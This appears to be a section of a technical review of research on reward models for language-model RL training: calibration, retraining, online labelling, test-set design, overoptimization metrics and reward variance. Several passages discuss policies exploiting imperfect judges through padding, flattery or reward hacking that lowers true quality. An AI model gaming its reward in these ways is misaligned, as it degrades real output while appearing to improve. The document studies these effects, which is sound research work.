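The best evidence that a reward model can stay reliable comes from mathematics, where researchers can check every response against an answer key. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 responses over the run. The researchers checked all of them against the answer key, which the reward model never saw.

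Their reward model, built by the company where they work, has about 26 billion parameters. It answers the question of whether a response's final answer is correct and returns a probability $p$. The researchers averaged $p$ over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then converted it into a reward with

$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big), \qquad a = 1.036,\quad b = -0.556.$$

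An initial probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The values of $a$ and $b$ were fitted to 1,024 labelled responses from four other models and stayed fixed during training. The comparison judge used the same underlying language model, prompt and calibration data, but took its probability directly from the model's next-token prediction.

On the policy's responses, the reward model's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the comparison judge. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. If the policy had been exploiting the reward model, its average reward would have risen above its accuracy. Accuracy on MATH500, a held-out set of 500 problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the rewards came from the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards raised it to only 72.8%, so training alone does not explain the gain.

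Better calibration made less difference to the policy than these figures might suggest. The policy trained with the comparison judge scored 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference between the two policies is within the noise. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the eight responses to a problem from each response's reward, so underestimating all eight by the same amount has no effect. In 57% of the groups, the eight responses were all correct or all incorrect, so the policy could learn little from either judge's ranking of them.

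The comparison judge's average reward also stayed below the true value, by 0.09 to 0.13. Neither judge showed signs of being exploited, so the stability may be due more to the setting than to the new reward model.

It helps that the reward model in this setting has to answer only one question, which has a definite answer. Padding or flattery can't make a wrong number right, although it might still fool a judge. A judge of stories, by contrast, has to weigh many qualities, and a policy can exaggerate any of them. Even so, a checkable answer doesn't guarantee a reliable reward. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward model scored other models' code, only 74% of the responses it scored above 0.9 before calibration were right. The reward model reads code without running it, so it can miss a case that fails a hidden test.

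The policy was also much smaller than the judge, with 1.7 billion parameters against 26 billion, so the judge probably recognised most of the errors the policy could make. In the story experiment, larger judges generally trained better policies, and the largest policy was the first to decline. A laboratory training its strongest model would have no judge with such an advantage.

The mathematics run was also short, at 25,600 responses. The 8-billion-parameter story policy wrote about 50,000 stories before it peaked at step 130, and the 4-billion-parameter one wrote about 120,000 before it peaked. Stopping the story runs after 25,600 responses would have missed both declines. The tasks and learning rates differ, so this comparison doesn't show that the mathematics run would have failed later, only that it ended after fewer responses than the story policies produced before declining.

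The same reward model was poorly calibrated in a second mathematics run, in which Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems it usually got wrong. The average estimated probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the responses were correct, compared with about 36% of those used to fit $a$ and $b$. The reward model scored too low on the full set of problems, where the policy was right more often, and too high on the hard ones, where it was right less often. A large improvement in the policy could upset the calibration in the same way, but the policy improved only modestly in the 100-step run. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting $a$ and $b$ on about 100 labelled responses to hard problems, but they did not try this during training.

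The policy still improved on the hard problems, reaching 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. Both mathematics results come from single training runs on one policy.

### Retraining without new human labels

If a reward model becomes unreliable because the policy has changed, one option is to retrain it on the new policy's responses. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to do this without collecting more human labels. They trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way, then sampled ten responses to each instruction from the trained policy. They grouped responses with the same meaning, and if at least half fell into one group, they took a preferred response from that group and a rejected one from outside it. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and the original human labels,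 then trained a new policy from the original starting point.

On AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, a simulated judge preferred the new LLaMA-7B policy to a fixed reference model in 50.2% of comparisons, versus 46.8% for ordinary PPO. In a separate version with human labels and human judges, the rates were 57.4% and 55.1%. These gains are uncertain because each rate has a sampling margin of about 3.5 points and the PPO figures come from an earlier paper.

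The new labels were also weak, agreeing with the simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model labelled pairs of the policy's responses. The method treats the most common meaning as the best one, which suits questions with a single answer. But if the policy makes the same mistake in most of its responses, the retrained reward model will learn to prefer that mistake.

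When Ackermann and colleagues later implemented the method, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. Their own remedy was to reweight the original labelled pairs. They tested it by retraining the reward model with new weights after every 100,000 training responses. They also moved the reference point for the drift penalty from the original policy to the latest one, because they expected the new reward model to be most accurate there.

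On a summarisation task with Pythia-1B, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with the method, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task, the gains were only three or four points. A gold reward model judged most of the results, but the method also helped when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements.

Another experiment separated the parts of the method, using one summarisation run for each version:

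| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value estimates reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new reference point | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, even though the reward model stays the same. Weakening the drift penalty in PPO was not enough to match the full method.

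Extreme weights make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which made them nearly equal. A pair that had become 22,000 times as likely under the new policy got at most 1% more weight than an unchanged pair. Other exponents up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. The remaining gain is therefore hard to credit to the reward model adapting to the new policy. Some of it could come from the extra retraining or from chance.

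The method also requires the probability that the original policy assigned to every response in the preference data. A team that wrote its own training pairs can calculate this, but it usually can't be done for a public reward model trained on responses from many sources.

Later methods update the reward model during policy training, using different sources of new information. *Cooper* (2025) gives the reward model a reference answer for each problem, and *SPARK* (2025) trains a single model as both policy and judge, using its responses to checkable problems as training data for judging. Both depend on tasks with known answers. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's responses, without further human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model using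 its own scores of the policy's responses. Without an external check on correctness, such updates may reinforce errors the reward model already makes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead keeps the reward model fixed and changes only how the policy learns from it.

### Paying for fresh labels

New labels on the current policy's responses provide the missing information, but they have to be collected during training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues measured how many labels this takes with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). In their offline baseline, the starting policy wrote all the response pairs before training began. In the online version, the current policy wrote responses to 64 prompts at a time, and the reward model and the policy both learned from the new labels before the next batch.

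The best online version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline baseline's results with 200,000. Fresh responses were only part of the reason. This version also sampled 16 responses to each prompt and requested a label for the pair on which 100 small add-on networks disagreed most, which made each label more informative. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate from these curves to project a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

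A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and judged the final policies. Human labelling would be slower because each update has to wait for 64 judgements. Collecting 20,000 labels this way takes about 310 rounds during training, whereas an offline team can gather all its labels in advance. One compromise is to collect labels in larger blocks. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that gathered 25,600 labels on the latest policy's outputs, then retrained the reward model and policy from scratch on all the labels collected so far. This version also improved on the offline baseline, but each block requires another full training run.

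Training was unstable even though the reward model kept learning from new labels on the current policy's responses. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and this one did too until the researchers changed the policy update. The original update multiplies the change in a response's log-probability by $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response beats its rival. For a pair with chances of 0.7 and 0.3, the multipliers are 0.2 and −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to the multipliers stopped the collapse. A constant of 0.05, for example, changes them to 0.25 and −0.15, so the update pushes up the better response more than it pushes down the worse one.

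## Do the test responses have to come from the policy being trained?

Test responses may not have to come from the policy being trained. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that responses sampled from the policy's starting model did not consistently predict training results better than responses from other models. If this holds generally, teams could keep using existing benchmark responses instead of paying to label their own policy's responses. However, the reward models in this experiment differed in a way that gave responses from the starting model little chance to show an advantage.

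### Ten reward models with flipped labels

All ten reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the policy. They were trained on the same pool of about 112,000 preference pairs, but with a different share of the labels reversed for each model. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 combinations without any human labelling.

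To measure how well a substitute worked, Wen and colleagues defined the normalised drop ratio:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_G) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward of a policy's responses, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_r$ is the policy optimised with the substitute, and $\pi_G$ is the policy optimised with the gold reward model under the same settings. If optimising with the gold reward model raises $J$ from 1.0 to 3.0 and optimising with the substitute raises it from 1.0 to 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative ratio means optimisation made the policy worse.

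The researchers optimised the policy by best-of-n with $n = 1280$ and by PPO without a drift penalty. They used the same 2,733 distinct prompts from RewardBench to test the reward models and to optimise the policy. They then replaced RewardBench's responses with responses from one model at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio, with the spread over 64 fresh draws of responses.

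| Source of test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the policy) | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation of the five for best-of-n and the highest for PPO. For best-of-n, the correlation with the original responses was higher by nearly three times the spread. For PPO, the policy's own responses led the original responses and Qwen2's by an amount within the spread, and only their lead over Vicuna's was clearly larger.

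The spread covers only the choice of test responses, not variation between PPO runs, which may be greater. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues compare several drift penalties using the same reward models. With no penalty, the correlation is 0.484, but the main experiment gives 0.610 for what appears to be the same setting. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst sources in the PPO column, so the column can't establish which source is best.

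A drift penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation between reward model accuracy and the results from 0.484 to 0.669, perhaps because it made training more stable. But with this penalty, the policy trained with the most accurate reward model tended to rank lower among the trained policies.

### What random label noise leaves out

Flipping labels at random weakens a reward model without giving it a particular dislike of any model's responses. Suppose annotators prefer the better response in a pair with probability $p$, and the researchers flip a share $\alpha$ of the labels. The probability that the label favours the better response becomes

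$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\alpha)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, $p'$ is 0.74. As long as $\alpha$ is below one half, the labels still favour the better response, whatever its source. With limited data, the weaker signal leads to more mistakes, but there is no reason for them to be concentrated in responses from one source. Test sets from different sources should therefore rank the ten reward models in much the same order, even if the source matters a lot for reward models with other faults.

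A matched test set is most useful for detecting a systematic fault. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives an example from mathematics. Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer solutions, so a reward model trained on Qwen's solutions may misjudge Llama's. The Pythia reward models were trained on responses from different sources, and testing them on the policy's responses ranked them in nearly the opposite order from testing them on other models' responses. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models were all trained on the same responses and shared the policy's base model.

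The researchers also trained one group of reward models from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another on growing shares of the training data. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the results much less well in the group that varied the amount of training data. But they did not repeat the comparison of response sources for either group, so the evidence against matching comes only from the reward models with flipped labels.

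The errors of these reward models were not pure noise, however. If true quality and the errors were independent and normally distributed, accuracy would determine how much of the measured improvement was real. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation numerically, but it simplifies to

$$d = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big),$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of the gold reward, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, and $d$ is the real share of the improvement. An accuracy of 75% gives 50%, and an accuracy of 90% gives about 90%. In the best-of-n experiment, some reward models fell well off this curve. When the reward model with no flipped labels served as gold, the gold score hardly fell under strong selection. When the one with 15% of its labels flipped served as gold, the score fell for nearly all the substitutes. Reward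 models with similar accuracy can thus differ in how badly they fail under optimisation, even when they differ only in their labels.

The matched responses also came from the policy before optimisation, and PPO without a drift penalty can change a policy a lot. Even under best-of-n, random samples poorly represent the selected responses. Only about one random pair in 640 would contain a response in the top 1/1280 by quality.

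*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports an experiment that uses 13 public reward models and so does not depend on flipped labels. The researchers weighted each test item by how likely the policy was to write its responses. If accuracy predicted training results poorly because the test set contained too many unlikely responses, the weighting should have strengthened the correlation. It did not do so consistently, and the paper concludes that unlikely responses were not a main cause of the weak correlations.

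But the weights favored more probable responses only slightly, because the researchers used the average probability per token to keep long responses from getting almost no weight. Consider two 200-token responses with averages of 0.5 and 0.4. The first is about $10^{19}$ times as probable as the second, yet it contributes only 1.25 times as much to an item's weight. Weighting also can't add responses missing from the test set, so this result is only modest evidence against matching.

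### How good the test responses are

The quality of the test responses may matter more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues sampled many responses to each prompt and grouped them into bins by gold reward. They built test sets by taking the better response of each pair from one bin and the worse response from another, then measured how well accuracy on each set predicted the results of PPO and best-of-n. The most predictive sets for PPO paired high-ranked responses with mid-ranked ones. For best-of-n, pairing mid-ranked responses with low-ranked ones worked better.

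Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the policy ends up writing responses that rank high under the gold reward model. The reward model must then tell good responses from very good ones. This doesn't fully explain the best-of-n result, because picking one response out of 1,280 is also strong selection. These noisy reward models may all have ordered the top responses so poorly that accuracy on those responses could not distinguish one model from another.

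The PPO finding fits the theory of Zhang and colleagues, in which reward errors on the best responses do the most damage. They also used rubrics as reward models and measured the rubrics' accuracy at two levels of response quality. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a language model judges the response to meet. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics, then refined them by comparing pairs of responses and adding criteria that distinguished the two. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from stronger models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro.

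The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses written by the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and on pairs written by Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. GPT-4.1 labeled the pairs. The last column shows how often the policy trained on health questions beat Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric refined with | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the stronger model's responses | Win rate after training |
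|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% |

(Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing.)

On the policy's own responses, the rubric refined with one good pair scores slightly higher than the one refined with one great pair. On the stronger model's responses, the great-pair rubric scores 3.6 points higher, and it also produced the better policy in all four sets of training prompts. Here, only the test on the stronger model's responses identified the better rubric. In the last two rows, only the test on the policy's own responses did. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 prompts and has a margin of error of about three points, so neither comparison is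 strong evidence. Still, responses from a stronger related model may be a reasonable substitute for what the policy will write after training.

### Different prompts, or more responses to each

Changing the prompts had different effects under best-of-n and PPO. Wen and colleagues divided RewardBench into chat, hard chat, code, mathematics and safety prompts, then compared reward model accuracy in each category with results in every category. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results, while the correlations for the other prompt categories were 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for safety prompts. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so learning in one category can affect responses in another.

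The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, by rephrasing them or replacing them with new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing more of the prompts had little effect on the correlation for best-of-n but steadily lowered it for PPO. Accuracy on training examples also predicts results better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 does. Together, these findings support using the team's own prompts more strongly than the experiment supports using the policy's own responses.

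Sampling five responses per prompt instead of two gives the reward model ten pairs to order instead of one. This raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO, and it cut the spread between draws by more than half. Other measures of rank agreement did slightly better, reaching 0.677 for best-of-n and 0.688 for PPO. Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with correlations of 0.173 and 0.063.

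Having more responses per prompt helps partly because it gives more comparisons. A thousand responses make 500 pairs if each prompt has two, but 2,000 pairs if each has five. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

But people have to supply the labels, and ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. Wen and colleagues therefore simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes, especially on close pairs, and fixed the number of comparisons they could make. Extra responses still helped under best-of-n, though the gains shrank quickly when the budget was small, but they brought no significant advantage under PPO. In their conference slides, the researchers recommend collecting more responses per prompt rather than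 more prompts on a fixed budget, without mentioning the PPO result.

### Sixteen ways to build a mathematics test

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used public reward models, which can differ in both their systematic faults and their overall quality. They chose mathematics because responses can be checked against an answer key. Nine of their 14 reward models score a whole response, and five score each step of a solution. The policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, which is specialized for mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

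For each of 500 problems, a policy wrote 1,024 responses, and the researchers tracked how the quality of the selected response changed as $n$ grew. They fitted the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues to the results, once for ideal selection, $f$, and once for selection by the reward model under test, $g$. Their degree of overoptimization is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

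where $x$ is the square root of the KL from the starting policy and $k$ is the largest value reached. In one version, ideal selection means picking by the answer key. In the other, it means picking by a gold reward model.

If $g$ stays below $f$, then $\gamma$ is the share of the possible improvement that the reward model does not produce. A reward model that picked at random would score about 1, even though it would not have led the policy to exploit anything. So $\gamma$ measures ordinary weakness in a reward model as well as overoptimization in the usual sense. With the mathematics policy and the answer key, the reward models' scores ranged from 0.416 (best) to 0.994 (worst).

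Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scored responses for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict it with less computation. They compared 16 designs. The table shows the share of variation in $\gamma$ that some of them explained ($r^2$), and one further single-source comparison. Except in the first and last rows, the correct response is a human solution that GPT-4o rewrote step by step.

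| Correct response | Incorrect response | Mathematics policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten | One from Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rewritten | One from Qwen1.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Rewritten | One from Mixtral 8x7B | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Rewritten | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
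| Rewritten | Three GPT-4o responses that differ in style | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Based on these results, Kim and colleagues recommend that test makers keep correct and incorrect responses alike in everything except correctness, compare several responses of each kind, and take the responses from a variety of models.

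The original RewardBench mathematics items, in the first row, show why the responses need to be similar. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while the incorrect GPT-4 responses were much longer. A small reward model based on Pythia-1.4B scored 95.1% on these items, but its score fell to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions at greater length. It had apparently been choosing the shorter response. It was also the worst of the 14 reward models at picking correct answers in best-of-64.

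The evidence also strongly supports using several comparisons. Using three randomly sourced incorrect responses instead of one raised $r^2$ by about 0.1 for both policies. Redrawing the random responses barely changed the results.

The advice on variety needs more qualification. Responses from randomly chosen models beat responses from any single model the researchers tried, but the pool of eleven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, contained neither policy. The comparison with style variations doesn't show that a mix of models is better than the policy either. Three independent samples from the policy could contain three different mistakes, just as responses from three models can, whereas three versions of one response are likely to repeat the same mistake.

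### Tuning a benchmark to overoptimization

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark design only because it predicts $\gamma$ well. They compare two ways of scoring the same test set, which has three correct and three incorrect responses per problem. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if every correct response outscores every incorrect one, while pairwise scoring averages over the nine pairs of correct and incorrect responses. For the mathematics policy, all-or-nothing scoring explained more of the variation in $\gamma$ (0.94, against 0.89), but pairwise scoring explained more of the variation in PPO results (0.83, against 0.74).

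Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. A simpler explanation is that they calculated $\gamma$ from best-of-n results. A design tuned to $\gamma$ is therefore tuned to best-of-n, where one badly overrated response can be chosen over better ones. PPO learns from the scores of many responses, so ranking them partly correctly still helps.

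The PPO figures are also uncertain. The ten policies, each trained with a different reward model, solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 test problems. Each result has a sampling margin of error of about four percentage points, nearly as large as the whole range. Best-of-64 results with the same policy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%, so they rank the reward models much more clearly. The evidence for the recommended designs is therefore stronger for best-of-n selection than for PPO training.

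Kim and colleagues extended the design to code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 with the Llama policy. The design predicted the code results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, its rank correlation was above 0.6, again higher than those of the other two benchmarks, but its $r^2$ was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues did not test PPO in either domain.

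### Variety or a match

Kim and colleagues favour varied sources partly because reward models are used to score responses from many models. This reason applies to a public benchmark, whose makers don't know which policies people will train. For a team training one policy, averaging over other models can hide how a reward model scores that policy's responses.

Suppose reward model C orders 80% of response pairs correctly for each of ten source models but only 55% for the policy being trained, while reward model D orders 76% correctly for all eleven. C scores 77.7% and D scores 76% on a benchmark that draws equally on all eleven. Leaving out the policy widens C's lead to four points, even though D is 21 points better on the policy's responses.

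Varied test responses are enough when reward models differ mainly in overall quality, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They can also work for public reward models used to select among responses. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2, which uses responses from many models, predicted their best-of-16 results well. But reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rather than on the policy's own Tulu line, gave poor PPO results that were not predicted by scores on either RewardBench 2 or the starting policy's own responses.

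A drawback of a policy-matched test set is that its responses all come from one model, and Kim and colleagues found that the usefulness of single-source tests depended heavily on which model wrote the responses. If the policy's samples for a prompt are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect, they also provide few comparisons that can distinguish between reward models. A varied pool can supply better and worse responses to the same prompt, including some that the policy may learn to write only later.

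## Which measures that depend on the policy predict training better than accuracy?

Two measures have predicted training results better than accuracy in at least some experiments. Reward variance is how widely a reward model's scores spread across the policy's responses to one prompt. Harm-aware accuracy does not count ranking mistakes that are unlikely to mislead the policy. Neither is reliable enough to be the only basis for choosing a reward model. The best result for reward variance comes from only six reward models, one of which was deliberately built to have low variance. In the main test of harm-aware accuracy, its correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4.

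### How far apart the scores are

For a prompt $x$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, while variance depends only on the size of the difference. A team can therefore measure variance without any labels, but the result doesn't show whether the reward model is right.

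Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%. Two hypothetical reward models both rank them correctly.

| Response | Wide reward model | Narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Third | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Worst | −0.90 | −0.03 |
| Reward variance | 0.45 | 0.0005 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and raising the logit makes the response more probable. Policy gradient training changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate

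$$\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big).$$

For the best response, this rate is 0.225 with the wide reward model and 0.0075 with the narrow one. After one step of size 1, the probability of the best response rises from 25% to 30.9% with the wide reward model, but only to 25.2% with the narrow one. If all the scores were equal, every rate would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Real training also has to estimate these rates from a few sampled responses, and the sampling error can easily be larger than rates as small as the narrow model's.

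The drift penalty can make the loss permanent. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula for the ideal trained policy gives the best response a probability of almost 100% under the wide reward model and only 41% under the narrow one. Longer training would not raise the 41%, because beyond that point the penalty outweighs the small gain in reward.

Multiplying the narrow reward model's scores by 30 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues, who developed the theory of reward variance, warn that this can fail in practice because it also multiplies the sampling error. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling the rewards did not change the trends.

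### What the theorems prove

Razin and colleagues first prove a lower limit on training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time it takes for the average reward on a prompt to rise by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{1/3}},$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the drift penalty, the maximum response length and the policy's architecture. The limit applies both to the reward used for training and to true quality. In the example above, the narrow reward model's variance is 900 times lower, so its minimum training time is nearly ten times longer if $C$ is the same. High variance removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee fast learning.

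Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every response correctly but raises true quality arbitrarily slowly, because its scores are nearly equal. Another reward model misorders almost every pair and still raises true quality quickly. It gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, so the policy moves towards that response and the order of the rest hardly matters. This works quickly only if the policy already writes the good response reasonably often, since the guaranteed training time is inversely proportional to that response's starting probability.

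The third theorem shows that which of two reward models trains a policy faster can depend on the starting policy. Suppose two starting policies are equally good on average, but one often produces good response P and almost never produces good response Q, while the other does the reverse. A reward model that gives a high score only to P improves the first policy quickly. It improves the second slowly, because nearly every response gets the same low score and the variance is therefore close to zero. A reward model that gives a high score only to Q has the opposite effect.

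The theorems assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, which real training doesn't have. The first theorem covers language models in general, but its limit could weaken if the policy's outputs became much more sensitive to its weights during training. The other two assume a simple policy with a separate logit for each response. They prove only that extreme reward models exist, so experiments are needed to show whether variance matters for ordinary ones.

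*MMR1* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images and text, proves that a basic policy gradient method without a drift penalty has an expected improvement on each prompt at least proportional to the variance of the rewards for that prompt's responses. The paper uses this result to select training prompts. The guaranteed improvement is in the reward used for training, which may not match true quality.

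### Six reward models and Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on the Pythia-2.8B policy and the five reward models they had trained on different mixes of responses. They added a sixth that was perfectly accurate but whose rewards had low variance. It used the scores of ArmoRM, the gold reward model, but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. On those prompts, this kept the order of the responses but removed nearly all the differences between their scores.

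To compare variances fairly, the researchers put the reward models on a common scale, using each model's scores for ten responses to each of 500 prompts. On this scale, the reward variance is the share of the total spread in scores that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. A variance of 0.314 means that 31% of the spread comes from these differences. The other 69% comes from differences between prompts, which can't help the policy choose between responses.

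The last column of the table ranks the reward models by how much the gold reward rose after one epoch of training with each, which in the researchers' software is half a pass over the prompts. This order follows from the rank correlations the researchers published.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Place by gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 3 |
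| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 2 |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 1 |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 4 |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 6 |
| Built for low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 5 |

The perfectly accurate reward model did worse than four reward models that ranked at least a third of the pairs of policy responses in the wrong order. It still did better than the reward model trained only on other models' responses. That reward model had almost three times the variance of the perfectly accurate one.

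The next table gives the correlation of each measure with the rise in gold reward. It includes two repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B, one with the same fine-tuning data and one with a policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's preferred responses. The combined measure is the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of response.

| Measure | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback fine-tuning |
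|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.409 | 0.259 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.283 | 0.290 | 0.050 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.507 | −0.070 | −0.507 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.286 |

In the main experiment, variance predicted training much better than either kind of accuracy, and the combined measure did better still. But with only six reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. In the last column, even the combined measure predicted little. The researchers attribute this to the five trained reward models having similar variances there, between 0.685 and 0.755, which left little for the measure to distinguish.

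The negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's responses depends on one of the six reward models, the one built for low variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses put the other five in the same order, so without the sixth, both measures have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the rise in gold reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses has a rank correlation of −0.3. Among the ordinarily trained reward models, the experiment therefore can't show that variance is a better guide than accuracy on the policy's responses, but it does suggest that both are better guides than accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, which come from other models.

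How much the multiplication by 0.001 handicaps the sixth reward model also depends on the training method. The researchers used RLOO, which carries the tiny scale of the scores into the policy update. GRPO in its original form divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, which would largely cancel the multiplication. This rescaling helps if the small differences in score reflect real quality, as they do here, but it magnifies noise if the differences are mostly noise.

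Variance mattered most early in training. For the first couple of epochs, the policy's gold reward rose faster with an imperfect reward model than with ArmoRM itself, whose variance was only 0.256. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to drift less from the starting policy by the time they reached a given gold reward. A team planning a long run therefore has more reason to value accuracy than these correlations suggest.

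High variance is also no help if the scores are wrong, as the runs with RM-Gemma-2B showed.

### Mistakes that do no harm

Reward variance treats all differences between scores alike. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* examines which mistakes affect the policy, using the same rule for how logits change. Under this rule, a response's logit rises only if the response scores above the policy's current average score, and it rises faster if the policy already writes that response often.

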